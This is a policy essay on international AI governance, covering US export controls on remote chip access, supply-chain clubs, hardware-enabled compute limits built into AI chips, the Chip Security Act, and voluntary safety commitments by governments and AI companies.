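The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent computing power from data centres in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to prevent such remote access from circumventing existing restrictions, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The bureau is part of the Commerce Department, but it says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

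Suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will give significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". An H100 counts for roughly 15,800 units, so about 760 of them reach the threshold, enough to perform 10²⁴ operations in five to six weeks. Operators cannot avoid the rule by dividing the work among linked data centres, because the threshold applies to their combined capacity.

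The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which American officials consider likely routes for diverting chips. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporters file reports. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or further licence requirements, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

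Alongside these controls, the United States leads Pax Silica, a supply-chain partnership that began in December 2025 with Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom as the other initial members. By August 2026 its declaration had 25 signatories. IANS reported that at the partnership's June summit, the American official Jacob Helberg urged members to specialise and rely on trusted partners instead of each building the whole supply chain at home.

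Pax Silica so far lacks some of what makes a club effective. Members commit to cooperate, but the partnership neither guarantees access to chips nor makes safety rules a condition of it. Singapore was a founding member, yet the November rule treats it as a diversion risk.

The US State Department has also considered pressing countries to choose between the American and Chinese camps. It drafted a letter to the 35 countries that had signed a separate American statement on AI opportunity in June. The draft warned against "duplicative initiatives" and said that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* reports that the department had not sent the letter by mid-August, and that the draft named neither China nor its World AI Cooperation Organization, some of whose members also belong to Pax Silica.

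Competition between two clubs weakens both as enforcers. Nordhaus's model allows only one club. Suppose a country would gain 10 from access to American chips, and the American club required safety rules that cost it 8. If that were the only club, the country would join, for a net gain of 2. But if a Chinese club offered technology worth 6 and required nothing in return, the country would prefer it unless the American club cut the cost of its rules to below 4. Forcing countries to choose would therefore make it harder to attach demanding rules to membership, unless the two clubs agreed on the same rules.

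### Controls built for rivalry

The export controls could provide some of the systems a common agreement would need. Officials already license shipments, exporters check their customers, and the new rule requires them to know who uses large data centres. The controls also keep advanced chips in fewer places, which makes the chips easier to track.

The main obstacle is that the November rule bases access on where a company or its parent has its headquarters, so a Chinese company cannot escape the rule by adopting any safety practice. By contrast, a country could escape the Montreal Protocol's trade limits by phasing out CFCs, and it can leave FATF's grey list by fixing its laws. The November rule therefore gives China a reason to find other chips but no reason to train AI more carefully.

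The United States would have to offer China renewed access to some chips in return for verified restraint. Suppose chip access is worth 10 to China, and the United States already denies 8 of that whatever China does. It could threaten to take away only the remaining 2. If it restored the other 8 in return for limits and inspections, China would lose all 10 by breaching the agreement. This would be risky for the United States because China could use the chips to catch up and then leave the agreement. The United States could reduce the risk by delivering the chips in small batches, or by renting out computing power that it could cut off.

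Such an offer looks unlikely now. The administration says its controls are meant to preserve the American lead, and an exchange would give up part of that lead. Controls designed for rivalry could more easily support common rules on third countries, since neither the United States nor China would gain if a smaller state or a private group built a dangerous system. China would also have to control its own chip exports, or buyers that the United States refused could turn to Chinese suppliers.

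### Disciplining the strongest member

A club's threat to expel a violator depends on how much the violator needs the other members. Suppose a club's AI market is worth 100, of which the United States accounts for 60 and four other members for 10 each. A small member that the club expelled would lose access to 90. If the club expelled the United States, the United States would lose access to 40 and each of the other members would lose access to 60, so they would hurt themselves more than the United States.

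In economic models, smaller members can exert some pressure. In the simulations by Farrokhi and Lashkaripour, a climate club that the European Union starts alone attracts every country, including the United States, but achieves only a third of the ideal emissions cut. By analogy, a large market such as the EU might secure modest AI safety rules by making them a condition of selling there. It would have much less chance of imposing a rule that made American companies give up their lead.

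FATF's treatment of the United States is a practical test. In March 2024 FATF upgraded the country from "non-compliant" to "largely compliant" on disclosing who owns companies (*United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering*, 2024). A year later the US Treasury exempted domestic companies from reporting their owners. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the Treasury had not decided how to address the resulting information gap. FATF was due to discuss a new evaluation of the United States in October 2026 and publish it in 2027. Money Laundering Bulletin's *The US might deserve poor marks in FATF's fifth MER* asks whether FATF would ever put the country on the grey list. A listing would also test whether banks would act on it, because few could afford to reduce their business with the United States.

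Trager and colleagues suggest reserving seats on the board of their proposed organisation for the countries with the most advanced AI industries. That might persuade the United States and China to join, but it would also give them more influence over judgments about their own conduct.

The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea also have some leverage, because they could in principle withhold machines, processors and memory from American companies. But all three depend on the United States for military support. The Dutch company ASML also builds the light sources for its most advanced machines in San Diego, so the American government could stop production of those machines before the Dutch government used them as a threat.

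## Limits built into AI chips

An embargo doesn't stop a violator from using the chips it already has. If the chips themselves blocked forbidden training runs, a violator would gain less (a lower *G*), and other states would have less need to punish it.

The most detailed proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, the first of three reports for ARIA, a British government research agency. They argue that rival powers would struggle to find an inspector they all trusted with deep access to their AI programmes, and that a security device on each AI chip could do the inspector's work.

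### How a chip would enforce a rule

Suppose states agree to cap each training run at 10²⁷ FLOP. To enforce this limit, manufacturers would seal each AI chip in an enclosure with a small second computer, the guarantee processor. In the strongest version, all data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through this processor.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) lists what the processor could observe: the chip's memory, instructions, traffic with other chips, operation count and power use. The processor could not observe what people do with the results, so a search for flaws in a computer system looks the same whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them.

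A frontier training run uses thousands of chips, so each guarantee processor also has to track how much work the others have done. It keeps a log with a separate entry for every chip and attaches the log to any data it sends. The receiving processor adds any entries missing from its own log and keeps the higher figure where the two logs differ.

Separate entries for each chip prevent double counting. If one chip performs 2,000 operations and a second chip adds 1,000 before returning the result, a single running total would count the first chip's 2,000 operations twice and reach 5,000 instead of 3,000. Petrie and Aarne estimate that the log for a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes the chips already exchange.

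When the count reaches 10²⁷ operations, the processor blocks further work on that run, but the chip stays usable for other purposes. States could instead set the processor only to certify, by signing a statement that a model took fewer than 10²⁷ operations without revealing the exact number or anything else about the model.

States can change the rule by updating the processor's software. The processor accepts an update only if it carries enough digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. Each version expires after a set period, such as three months. A chip without a valid new version either stops or reverts to a baseline ruleset, which permits only small jobs and work that the signers have permanently approved.

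If sensors in the enclosure detect tampering, the device erases its secret keys, so it can no longer sign statements that others would believe. A stricter version also destroys the AI chip. This response runs separately from the guarantee processor, so nobody can trigger it remotely. A simpler enclosure would only show inspectors that someone had opened it.

### Location checks and expiring licences

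Some simpler tools need only part of this design. They differ mainly in what happens when an owner refuses to cooperate.

| Tool | What it does | If the owner refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | Times a signal to show roughly where the chip is | The chip keeps working, but the checker notices the missing answer |
| Location lock | Lets the chip work only near an approved server | The chip stops or slows down |
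| Expiring licence | Lets the chip work until a set date | The chip stops on that date |
| FlexHEG, verification only | Certifies what work the chip has done | The chip keeps working, but other states get no proof |
| FlexHEG with enforced rules | Blocks forbidden work | The forbidden work does not run |

An expiring licence is in effect a remote off-switch. Petrie and colleagues consider it the only reliable kind, because a chip's owner could block a shutdown command but could not forge the signature needed to renew the licence. Expiring licences would also help when a state says it has lost chips. If 5,000 chips disappeared on the way to a data centre, the other states could refuse to renew their licences, so it would matter less whether the chips were really lost.

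However, a licence gives its issuer power over particular chip owners. A government could deny a licence to a company it disliked, while a shared rule would apply to every chip in the same way.

### Certify or block?

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie compare two kinds of agreement. Under a verification agreement, the chips certify what they run but can still run anything. If a state breaks the agreed limit, its rivals can retaliate by other means, most likely by ending their own restraint. Under a ruleset agreement, the chips block forbidden computations, and no state can change the rules alone.

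Aarne and Petrie expect a verification agreement to be more stable than a ruleset agreement if it works as intended, even though blocking violations sounds safer than detecting them. After a successful violation, the victim can lift its own limits under a verification agreement as soon as it discovers the breach, but under a ruleset agreement its chips remain bound by the rule, and it may need the violator's signature to change that.

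Their model makes the difference concrete. Let mutual compliance be worth 1 to each state and winning an AI race be worth *V*. A race ends in catastrophe with probability *r*, and otherwise the first state to cheat wins with probability *q*. Losing is worth nothing, like a catastrophe. The agreement holds if

*V*(1 − *r*)*q* < 1.

With *V* = 1.5 and *r* = 0.1, an agreement holds as long as *q*, a violator's chance of winning, is below 0.74. Suppose quick retaliation keeps *q* at 0.6 under a verification agreement, while *q* is 0.8 for a violator who escapes a ruleset. Cheating is then worth 0.81 in the first case and 1.08 in the second, so only the verification agreement holds. If winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5, neither holds. The result depends heavily on how much governments want to win, which chips cannot change.

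A ruleset built into chips has an advantage over a verification agreement if even a few hours of unrestricted computing could be decisive, since retaliation would come too late. It also makes a sudden collapse less likely, whereas when a verification agreement breaks down, every state has many unrestricted chips ready to use.

Petrie and colleagues also describe a compromise, the binding commitment. An owner applies a rule to its own chips for a fixed period and cannot remove it early. The United States could bind its chips for three months if China did the same, and each could renew before the period ended. If either did not renew, the other would have warning while both were still bound. This arrangement suits the reciprocal steps described earlier, and neither state would hold a key to the other's chips.

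### Whose signatures count

Under a shared ruleset, the holders of the signing keys decide what the chips allow. Suppose there are five holders: the United States, China, the European Union, India, and a bloc of smaller states that shares one key. The limit is 10²⁷ FLOP. After an accident, four want to lower it to 10²⁶, but China refuses.

| Signatures needed for a new rule | Who can block it | Who can impose it |
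|---|---|---|
| Five of five | Any one signer | Nobody, since all must agree |
| Four of five | Any two | Any four, against the fifth |
| Three of five | Any three | Any three, against the other two |

If all five must sign, the limit stays at 10²⁷ operations. Each signer's veto protects China from rules aimed at it, but also leaves the rules as loose as the least worried signer wants. A fixed limit also becomes looser in practice, because better algorithms achieve more with the same number of operations.

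If four signatures are enough, the others can lower the limit without China. But any four could also slow a type of chip used mainly in China, or block American training runs until the United States shared its models. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major powers to insist on a veto. A state might accept majority voting if it was unsure whether it would be in the majority or outvoted.

The signers also have to decide who may extend an old rule while they argue about a new one. If an extension needs all five signatures, any signer can shut down every chip in the system by refusing, and can demand concessions in return for signing. If one signature is enough, a signer could agree to a stricter rule and then secretly extend the old one for its own data centres.

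If an extension needs *e* of *n* signatures, then *n* − *e* + 1 signers can shut the system down by refusing to sign, and *e* signers can keep an old rule in force. These two numbers add up to *n* + 1, so changing the number of required signatures makes one abuse harder and the other easier. If three of five signatures are required, each abuse takes three signers. Technical checks, such as having chips prove which version they run, could help with secret extensions.

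This makes it doubtful that the hardware would replace a global authority. Of the regulator's five tasks, the chips could monitor, judge simple breaches and prevent them, which would remove much of the need for punishment. They could not write the rules or compensate those who lose out. Under four-of-five voting, the signers could make a rule, apply it to a state that had voted against it and compel obedience, and these are the defining powers of a global authority. If each signer had a veto, the arrangement would look more like the Security Council, whose permanent members can bind other states but block any decision against themselves.

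Legitimacy, meaning the right to rule, therefore depends on the voting rules. A country that shares one key with a hundred others would have little say over chips on its own territory. A baseline ruleset would limit the signers' power somewhat, as a bill of rights limits a government's. Aarne and Petrie would also like rules that restrict future rules, but nobody yet knows how to express "do not disadvantage a particular state" precisely enough for a chip to check.

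The system would also need an international body, which Aarne and Petrie expect to approve the design, oversee the factories and keep a register of chips. A verification agreement needs such a body too, but under it nobody would hold a key that can stop another state's computers.

### Old chips, hostile owners and new factories

Millions of chips without these features are already in use. Petrie and Aarne estimate that designers would need one to four years to add the features to all leading chips, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. So the changeover would take roughly four to eight years from when manufacturers started.

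Engineers could save time by adding a device to existing servers, such as a replacement for the network card that connects a chip to the rest of the cluster. Petrie and Aarne think a $10 million to $100 million project could make this possible within two to four years if the parts fit easily. Until then, states would have to register and inspect the older chips.

Another objection is that the restricted state could tamper with the device, since it owns the building, employs the guards and has years to study the device. Petrie and Aarne concede that a national government could probably defeat the best enclosures available today, but reply that it would have to do so on thousands of chips without inspectors noticing, at an unknown cost per chip. Sampling at the factory would also help. If inspectors took apart one device in every thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at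 least one of 1,000 compromised devices.

That reply is fairly convincing for physical tampering, which requires work on every chip. It is much weaker for a flaw in the shared software, which could affect all the chips at once. This is another reason to start with verification, since a failure would then leave the victim free to respond.

States can also leave the agreement by making chips without the device. Petrie and colleagues accept that no ruleset could bind a chip-making state permanently, but they expect an exit to be gradual enough for others to react. It would be slow for a country that imports all its chips, because it would have to build an industry first, but China already makes AI chips and could fill new data centres with them. The signers could spread production so that no country could make advanced chips alone, but China is working towards making them on its own.

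### Kill switches and the Chip Security Act

Governments also fear that a security device could hide a foreign off-switch. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip had a back door. Nvidia denied that it did.

Aarne and Petrie suggest several ways to build confidence in the device. Engineers from rival states could design it together and justify every choice, or publish the design and compare it with randomly selected chips. Each bloc could also supply its own guarantee processor, and the chip would work only if both gave the same result. That would protect each side from a hidden back door in the other's part, although either side could still stop the chip by making its processor give a different result. Joint design addresses the fear of a secret off switch, but if the ruleset's updates expire, withholding new ones would still be a known way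 to disable the chip.

No company appears to sell a chip with built-in rules that rival governments jointly sign. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne described a prototype that measured power use, and an early Nvidia security feature that could help prove what software had run, but only on a single server.

Location checks are closer to wide use because the United States wants to stop smuggling. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Nvidia announced in December 2025 that it had developed technology that could meet some of the proposed Chip Security Act's requirements, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*.

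The industry has made conflicting statements about whether tracking would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the act, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that they could do it (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)).

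The act is close to passing but is not yet law. On 8 December 2026 a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) says Congress was on track to pass the measures within days.

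The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee approved in March gave the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that officials could choose periodic audits instead of location signals, and that the text did not require the audits to be unannounced. An owner with advance notice could prepare for the audit.

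The clause on kill switches in the Chip Security Act says only that nobody may read the bill as requiring "a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page by the bill's supporters, quotes this clause but overstates it by saying that the bill forbids kill switches. The bill is meant to find diverted chips, not to block dangerous training runs. It could help states keep a chip register, but it would not enforce a limit on AI development.

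Chow (2026) reported China's response in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* in July, when senators moved to add the act and two other export measures to the defence bill. The package would also ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. China would therefore first experience chip security as a way to keep chips out of the country, under rules it had no part in writing. The tracking requirements would not cover chips China makes itself.

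## Voluntary commitments by governments and companies

Treaties, trade clubs and secure chips all take years to set up. Governments and companies can make voluntary commitments much faster, because they don't have to agree on penalties for breaking them. Most international commitments on frontier AI are voluntary, and companies made many of them at a government's request.

### When a bare promise holds

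A promise without penalties works best when the parties only need to coordinate. If two governments agree on a format for exchanging reports of AI accidents, neither gains by switching to one the other can't read. A public promise can also help in a stag hunt, where each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does, because it reassures each side that the other will.

A party that gains by breaking a promise may also lose customers, investors or staff because of it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, describes one example in an essay quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

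The table shows illustrative payoffs for a company whose rivals all keep their promises. If the company breaks a promise that outsiders care about, its payoff falls by 6 because it loses business and recruits.

| Promise | Keeps it | Breaks it | Does the promise hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a shared format for accident reports | 10 | 4 | Yes |
| Block dangerous requests to a chatbot | 10 | 14 − 6 = 8 | Yes |
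| Delay a powerful model until it is safe | 10 | 30 − 6 = 24 | No |

The promise to delay fails because a company gains by breaking it even when every other company keeps it. The gain may even be larger when its rivals wait. If the promise became law, a fine of 20 would reduce the payoff from breaking it to 4, and the company would delay.

Reputation also depends on what outsiders can see. Customers may notice that a chatbot gives dangerous answers, but they can't tell how well a company guards its model weights.

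### The case for soft law

Lawyers call international rules that lack full legal force "soft law". In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal (2000) call a rule soft if it creates little or no legal obligation, is imprecise, or gives third parties little or no power to interpret and apply it. The Financial Action Task Force's recommendations are soft law, although countries that the task force lists for ignoring them can face serious consequences.

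Abbott and Snidal argue that states often have good reasons to choose soft law. It is easier to negotiate, limits a state's sovereignty less, and lets governments try out a rule while they are unsure of its effects. Charles Lipson (1991), in *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?*, adds that informal agreements are quicker to make, simpler to revise, and don't need ratification. In the United States, a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting. But Lipson argues that an informal promise is a weaker sign that a government will keep its word.

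The United States never ratified the 1979 SALT II treaty on strategic arms, but both superpowers broadly kept to its main limits, which required little of them, until 1986. Non-binding agreements can also become binding later. In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of bank regulators from about a dozen rich countries, agreed on how much capital international banks should hold. The agreement had no legal force, but more than a hundred countries eventually adopted versions of it in their own banking rules.

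Voluntary commitments are easy to revise, which is useful for AI because rules go out of date quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its safety policy between February and July 2026, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). No treaty could change that fast, but the same flexibility lets a company weaken its commitments within weeks.

### What companies promised in Seoul

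In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in France in February 2025. The framework had to define the point at which a model's risks would be intolerable and explain how the company would keep them below it. If a company could not keep a model's risks below that point, it committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

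By September 2024, only four companies had published such frameworks, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). By March 2025, twelve had, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. Four more companies had joined the commitments by then, bringing the number of signatories to 20.

| | Published a framework | Published something narrower | Published nothing |
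|---|---|---|---|
| First 16 signatories | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI (draft) | IBM, Samsung | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |
| Later signatories | Magic, Nvidia | – | 01.AI, Minimax |

The Seoul commitments probably sped up some of this work, since most of the frameworks appeared shortly before the deadline. But the two governments could not penalise the companies that missed the deadline. The companies that had published nothing included all three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, 01.AI and Minimax). The Midas Project (2025), a campaign group, applied a stricter test and found that most of the first 16 companies had not kept every part of the promise. It counted Meta and xAI among these, although both had published a document.

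The frameworks often commit companies to little. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere lowest with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company could have scored 54 per cent, three times the median, by copying the best existing practice on every criterion. The scores measure what companies wrote down, and a company may do more or less than its framework says.

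Most frameworks are also vague about stopping, which was the most demanding part of the Seoul promise. They use phrases such as "may consider" a pause, and usually leave the decision to company executives. Some companies later weakened their frameworks. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards, but had dropped that commitment by August. Google DeepMind removed numerical benchmarks from some of its danger thresholds.

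The Seoul text lets companies change their approach if they publish their reasons. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes xAI and Google DeepMind made. Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, weakening its commitment to stop by dropping its promise to pause regardless of whether its rivals did. It explained the decision at length, as the Seoul text requires.

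### Two sets of promises to the White House

In 2023, 15 companies made eight commitments to the White House about testing, security and public trust, and Apple joined them in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers independently scored each company, using only what it had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about 76 per cent of the answers and settled the rest with their co-authors.

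The average score was 53 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 per cent and Apple lowest at 13 per cent. Companies did best on marking AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92 per cent, but half of them passed partly because they made no models that generate sound or images. The eight that did make such models averaged 84 per cent.

Protection of model weights was the weakest area, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The paper's abstract gives an average score of 17 per cent and its results section gives 23 per cent, but the company scores it describes fit the lower figure. Some companies may protect their weights well without saying how, since publishing the details could help thieves, but outsiders can't tell whether a company that keeps its security measures secret has any.

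Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government. This pattern supports Downs and colleagues' argument that high compliance may just mean that a promise requires little. Wang and colleagues did not measure what the companies were doing before they signed, so the study can't show how much the commitments changed the companies' behavior.

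Four developers made a similar promise at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, agreeing to let the British government test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet provided that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

On 29 September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed a new one-page accord with President Trump at the White House. Each company agreed to set up "robust internal controls", hire an independent auditor to check them, and have a board committee review the results, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The accord also covers protection against unintended access to computer systems, according to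 *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026). But the text sets no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026). Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, welcomed the audits but wanted the auditors to report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders.

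Outside auditors would still improve on the 2023 commitments, which had no way to check whether companies kept them. Trump also promised a committee of about ten people to oversee the accord and said he would soon name someone to lead the work. In early October he was expected to make Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his adviser on AI. It is unclear whether the committee has started work.

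### A model of voluntary promises

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses a mathematical model to study when voluntary commitments do better than either no rules or rules for everyone. In the model, two companies race for a prize. In each round, each company either takes precautions or skips them. A company that skips them moves 1.5 times as fast but may lose everything in a disaster.

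In the main example, the prize is worth 100 per round if the race runs at normal speed. If both companies take precautions, each gets 50 per round. If both skip them, they finish sooner, so each gets 75 per round unless there is a disaster. Both are better off skipping precautions when the chance of disaster is below one in three.

If one company is unsafe and its rival is safe, the unsafe company gets 150 if there is no disaster, and the safe one gets almost nothing. Against a rival that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, a safe company gets about 25 on average, while an unsafe one gets 112.5 multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster. A company therefore does better by being safe only if the chance of disaster is above about 78 per cent. Between 33 and 78 per cent, both companies would be better off if both were safe, but competition pushes them to be unsafe.

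Han and colleagues then let companies promise each other to take precautions. The promise takes effect only if both make it. A company can follow one of five strategies:

- Promise, take precautions if the rival promises too, and punish a rival that cheats.
- Do the same but never punish anyone.
- Promise and then cheat.
- Refuse to promise and openly skip precautions.
- Refuse to promise but take precautions anyway.

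Punishment slows down the company that cheats and usually the punisher too. Over time, companies tend to copy the strategies that earn the most. The table compares the results with those of a rule that punishes every unsafe company, whether or not it made a promise.

| Chance of disaster | Better for the two companies | No punishment | Punish every unsafe company | Punish only broken promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
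| Below 33% | Skipping precautions | Most skip them | Many take them if punishment is cheap and effective | Most skip them |
| 33–78% | Taking precautions | Most skip them | Many skip them if punishment is costly | More take them |
| Above 78% | Taking precautions | Most take them | Most take them | Most take them |

When risk is low, companies can refuse to promise to take precautions and move fast without being punished. When risk is medium, refusing gives them no advantage over companies that make conditional promises, because those companies also skip precautions when their rival won't promise. Companies that break their promise do badly as long as punishment hurts them much more than it hurts the punisher. If punishment slows both equally, some companies that break their promise survive.

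In this model, companies choose whether to make a promise, but either the rival or an outside institution punishes any breach, and everyone can see who cheated. The Seoul commitments and the White House accord have no such punishment, so the model's good results don't apply to them. Han and colleagues suggest that companies could enforce their promises through legal contracts. Companies in the same country could go to court over a breach, but rival governments could not.

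The model also counts only the companies' earnings. In it, a disaster ruins the company that skipped precautions and harms nobody else, so Han and colleagues regard extra caution at low risk as over-regulation. People who might be hurt would hardly accept a 30 per cent chance of disaster so that companies could expect to earn more. If the model included harm to the public, strict rules for everyone would make sense at much lower levels of risk.

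### Promises that depend on rivals

Several companies already make their safety promises conditional, though not in the way Han and colleagues propose. Under its framework, Google DeepMind may consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models when deciding whether to release it. Meta's main danger threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely" make a catastrophe possible. An earlier Anthropic policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival had passed the same danger threshold without equivalent protection.

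A reasonable argument for such clauses is that a company prevents little harm by withholding a dangerous capability that is already available elsewhere. But the clauses can also lower standards step by step. If two companies take turns releasing models, and each accepts 10 per cent more risk than the other's latest model carries, the accepted risk almost doubles after seven releases.

In its current policy, Anthropic instead promises to be stricter in certain situations involving models that could replace its research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models are safe, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

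These promises don't cover a close race with a careless rival, which is the most dangerous case in the race model by Armstrong and his colleagues. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too, but does not promise one. It argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. One executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

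Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, but game theory supports part of it, because a company that stops alone loses its position while its competitors continue. Anthropic is a leading author of voluntary commitments, yet it does not expect them to be enough. Its policy concludes that the best solution is probably for third parties to govern all frontier developers and judge whether their safety arguments are adequate.

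### What one company can do alone

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called in September 2026 for slower progress in AI capabilities. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had voluntarily delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve its security and alignment. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei calls the delay substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

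The delay will probably do little to slow the field as a whole, because Anthropic's smaller experiments continue and its rivals have not stopped. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). That figure is very uncertain because it comes from a model of future AI progress. The delay may still make Anthropic's next model safer, which was its main purpose.

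Anthropic also promised not to use each frontier model to research how to make later models more capable until 14 days after its training ended. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested both ideas in the AI Futures Project's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Even a 126-day delay is much less than the extra year or two that Amodei hopes slower progress could provide.

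Investors did not appear to punish Anthropic for these steps. Its shares rose by about 8 per cent in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors might react differently to a delay that let a rival overtake the company.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from July, had 1,386 signatories from frontier AI companies by September. It says that competition pressures every company and country not to slow down alone, and it asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research. It doesn't ask for an immediate slowdown or commit the signatories' employers to anything.

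### Permission to slow down together

Companies could slow down together so that none falls behind, but competition law may prevent this. It generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, because customers then pay more or get less. A joint delay of new AI models could look like such an agreement even if its purpose was safety.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work need not wait for one.

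A lawsuit doesn't show that the companies did anything illegal, and each can still slow down alone. But the legal risk may discourage them from discussing dates or limits, which they would have to do to slow down together. Official guidance on what they may discuss would reduce that risk. A law requiring every developer to wait would largely remove it, since the companies would not have to agree among themselves.

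American permission for a joint slowdown would not apply in the EU, China and other jurisdictions, which have their own competition laws. Companies from several countries might therefore need approval from several governments. Governments have to take part even when companies want to make an agreement voluntarily.

### Do promises lead to law or replace it?

Voluntary safety frameworks have influenced binding rules. Anthropic (2026) says its policy and similar ones helped inform California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. Anthropic has an interest in claiming this influence, but the connection is visible in the rules. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and the EU code requires signatories to submit theirs to the EU's AI Office.

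Rules can spread without a treaty when companies try out a practice and separate governments then make it compulsory in their own territory. A company that operates in California and Europe has to meet similar demands in both places, although neither government can give the other orders. This works only where a government chooses to pass the law, and it can't make a state restrain its own secret projects.

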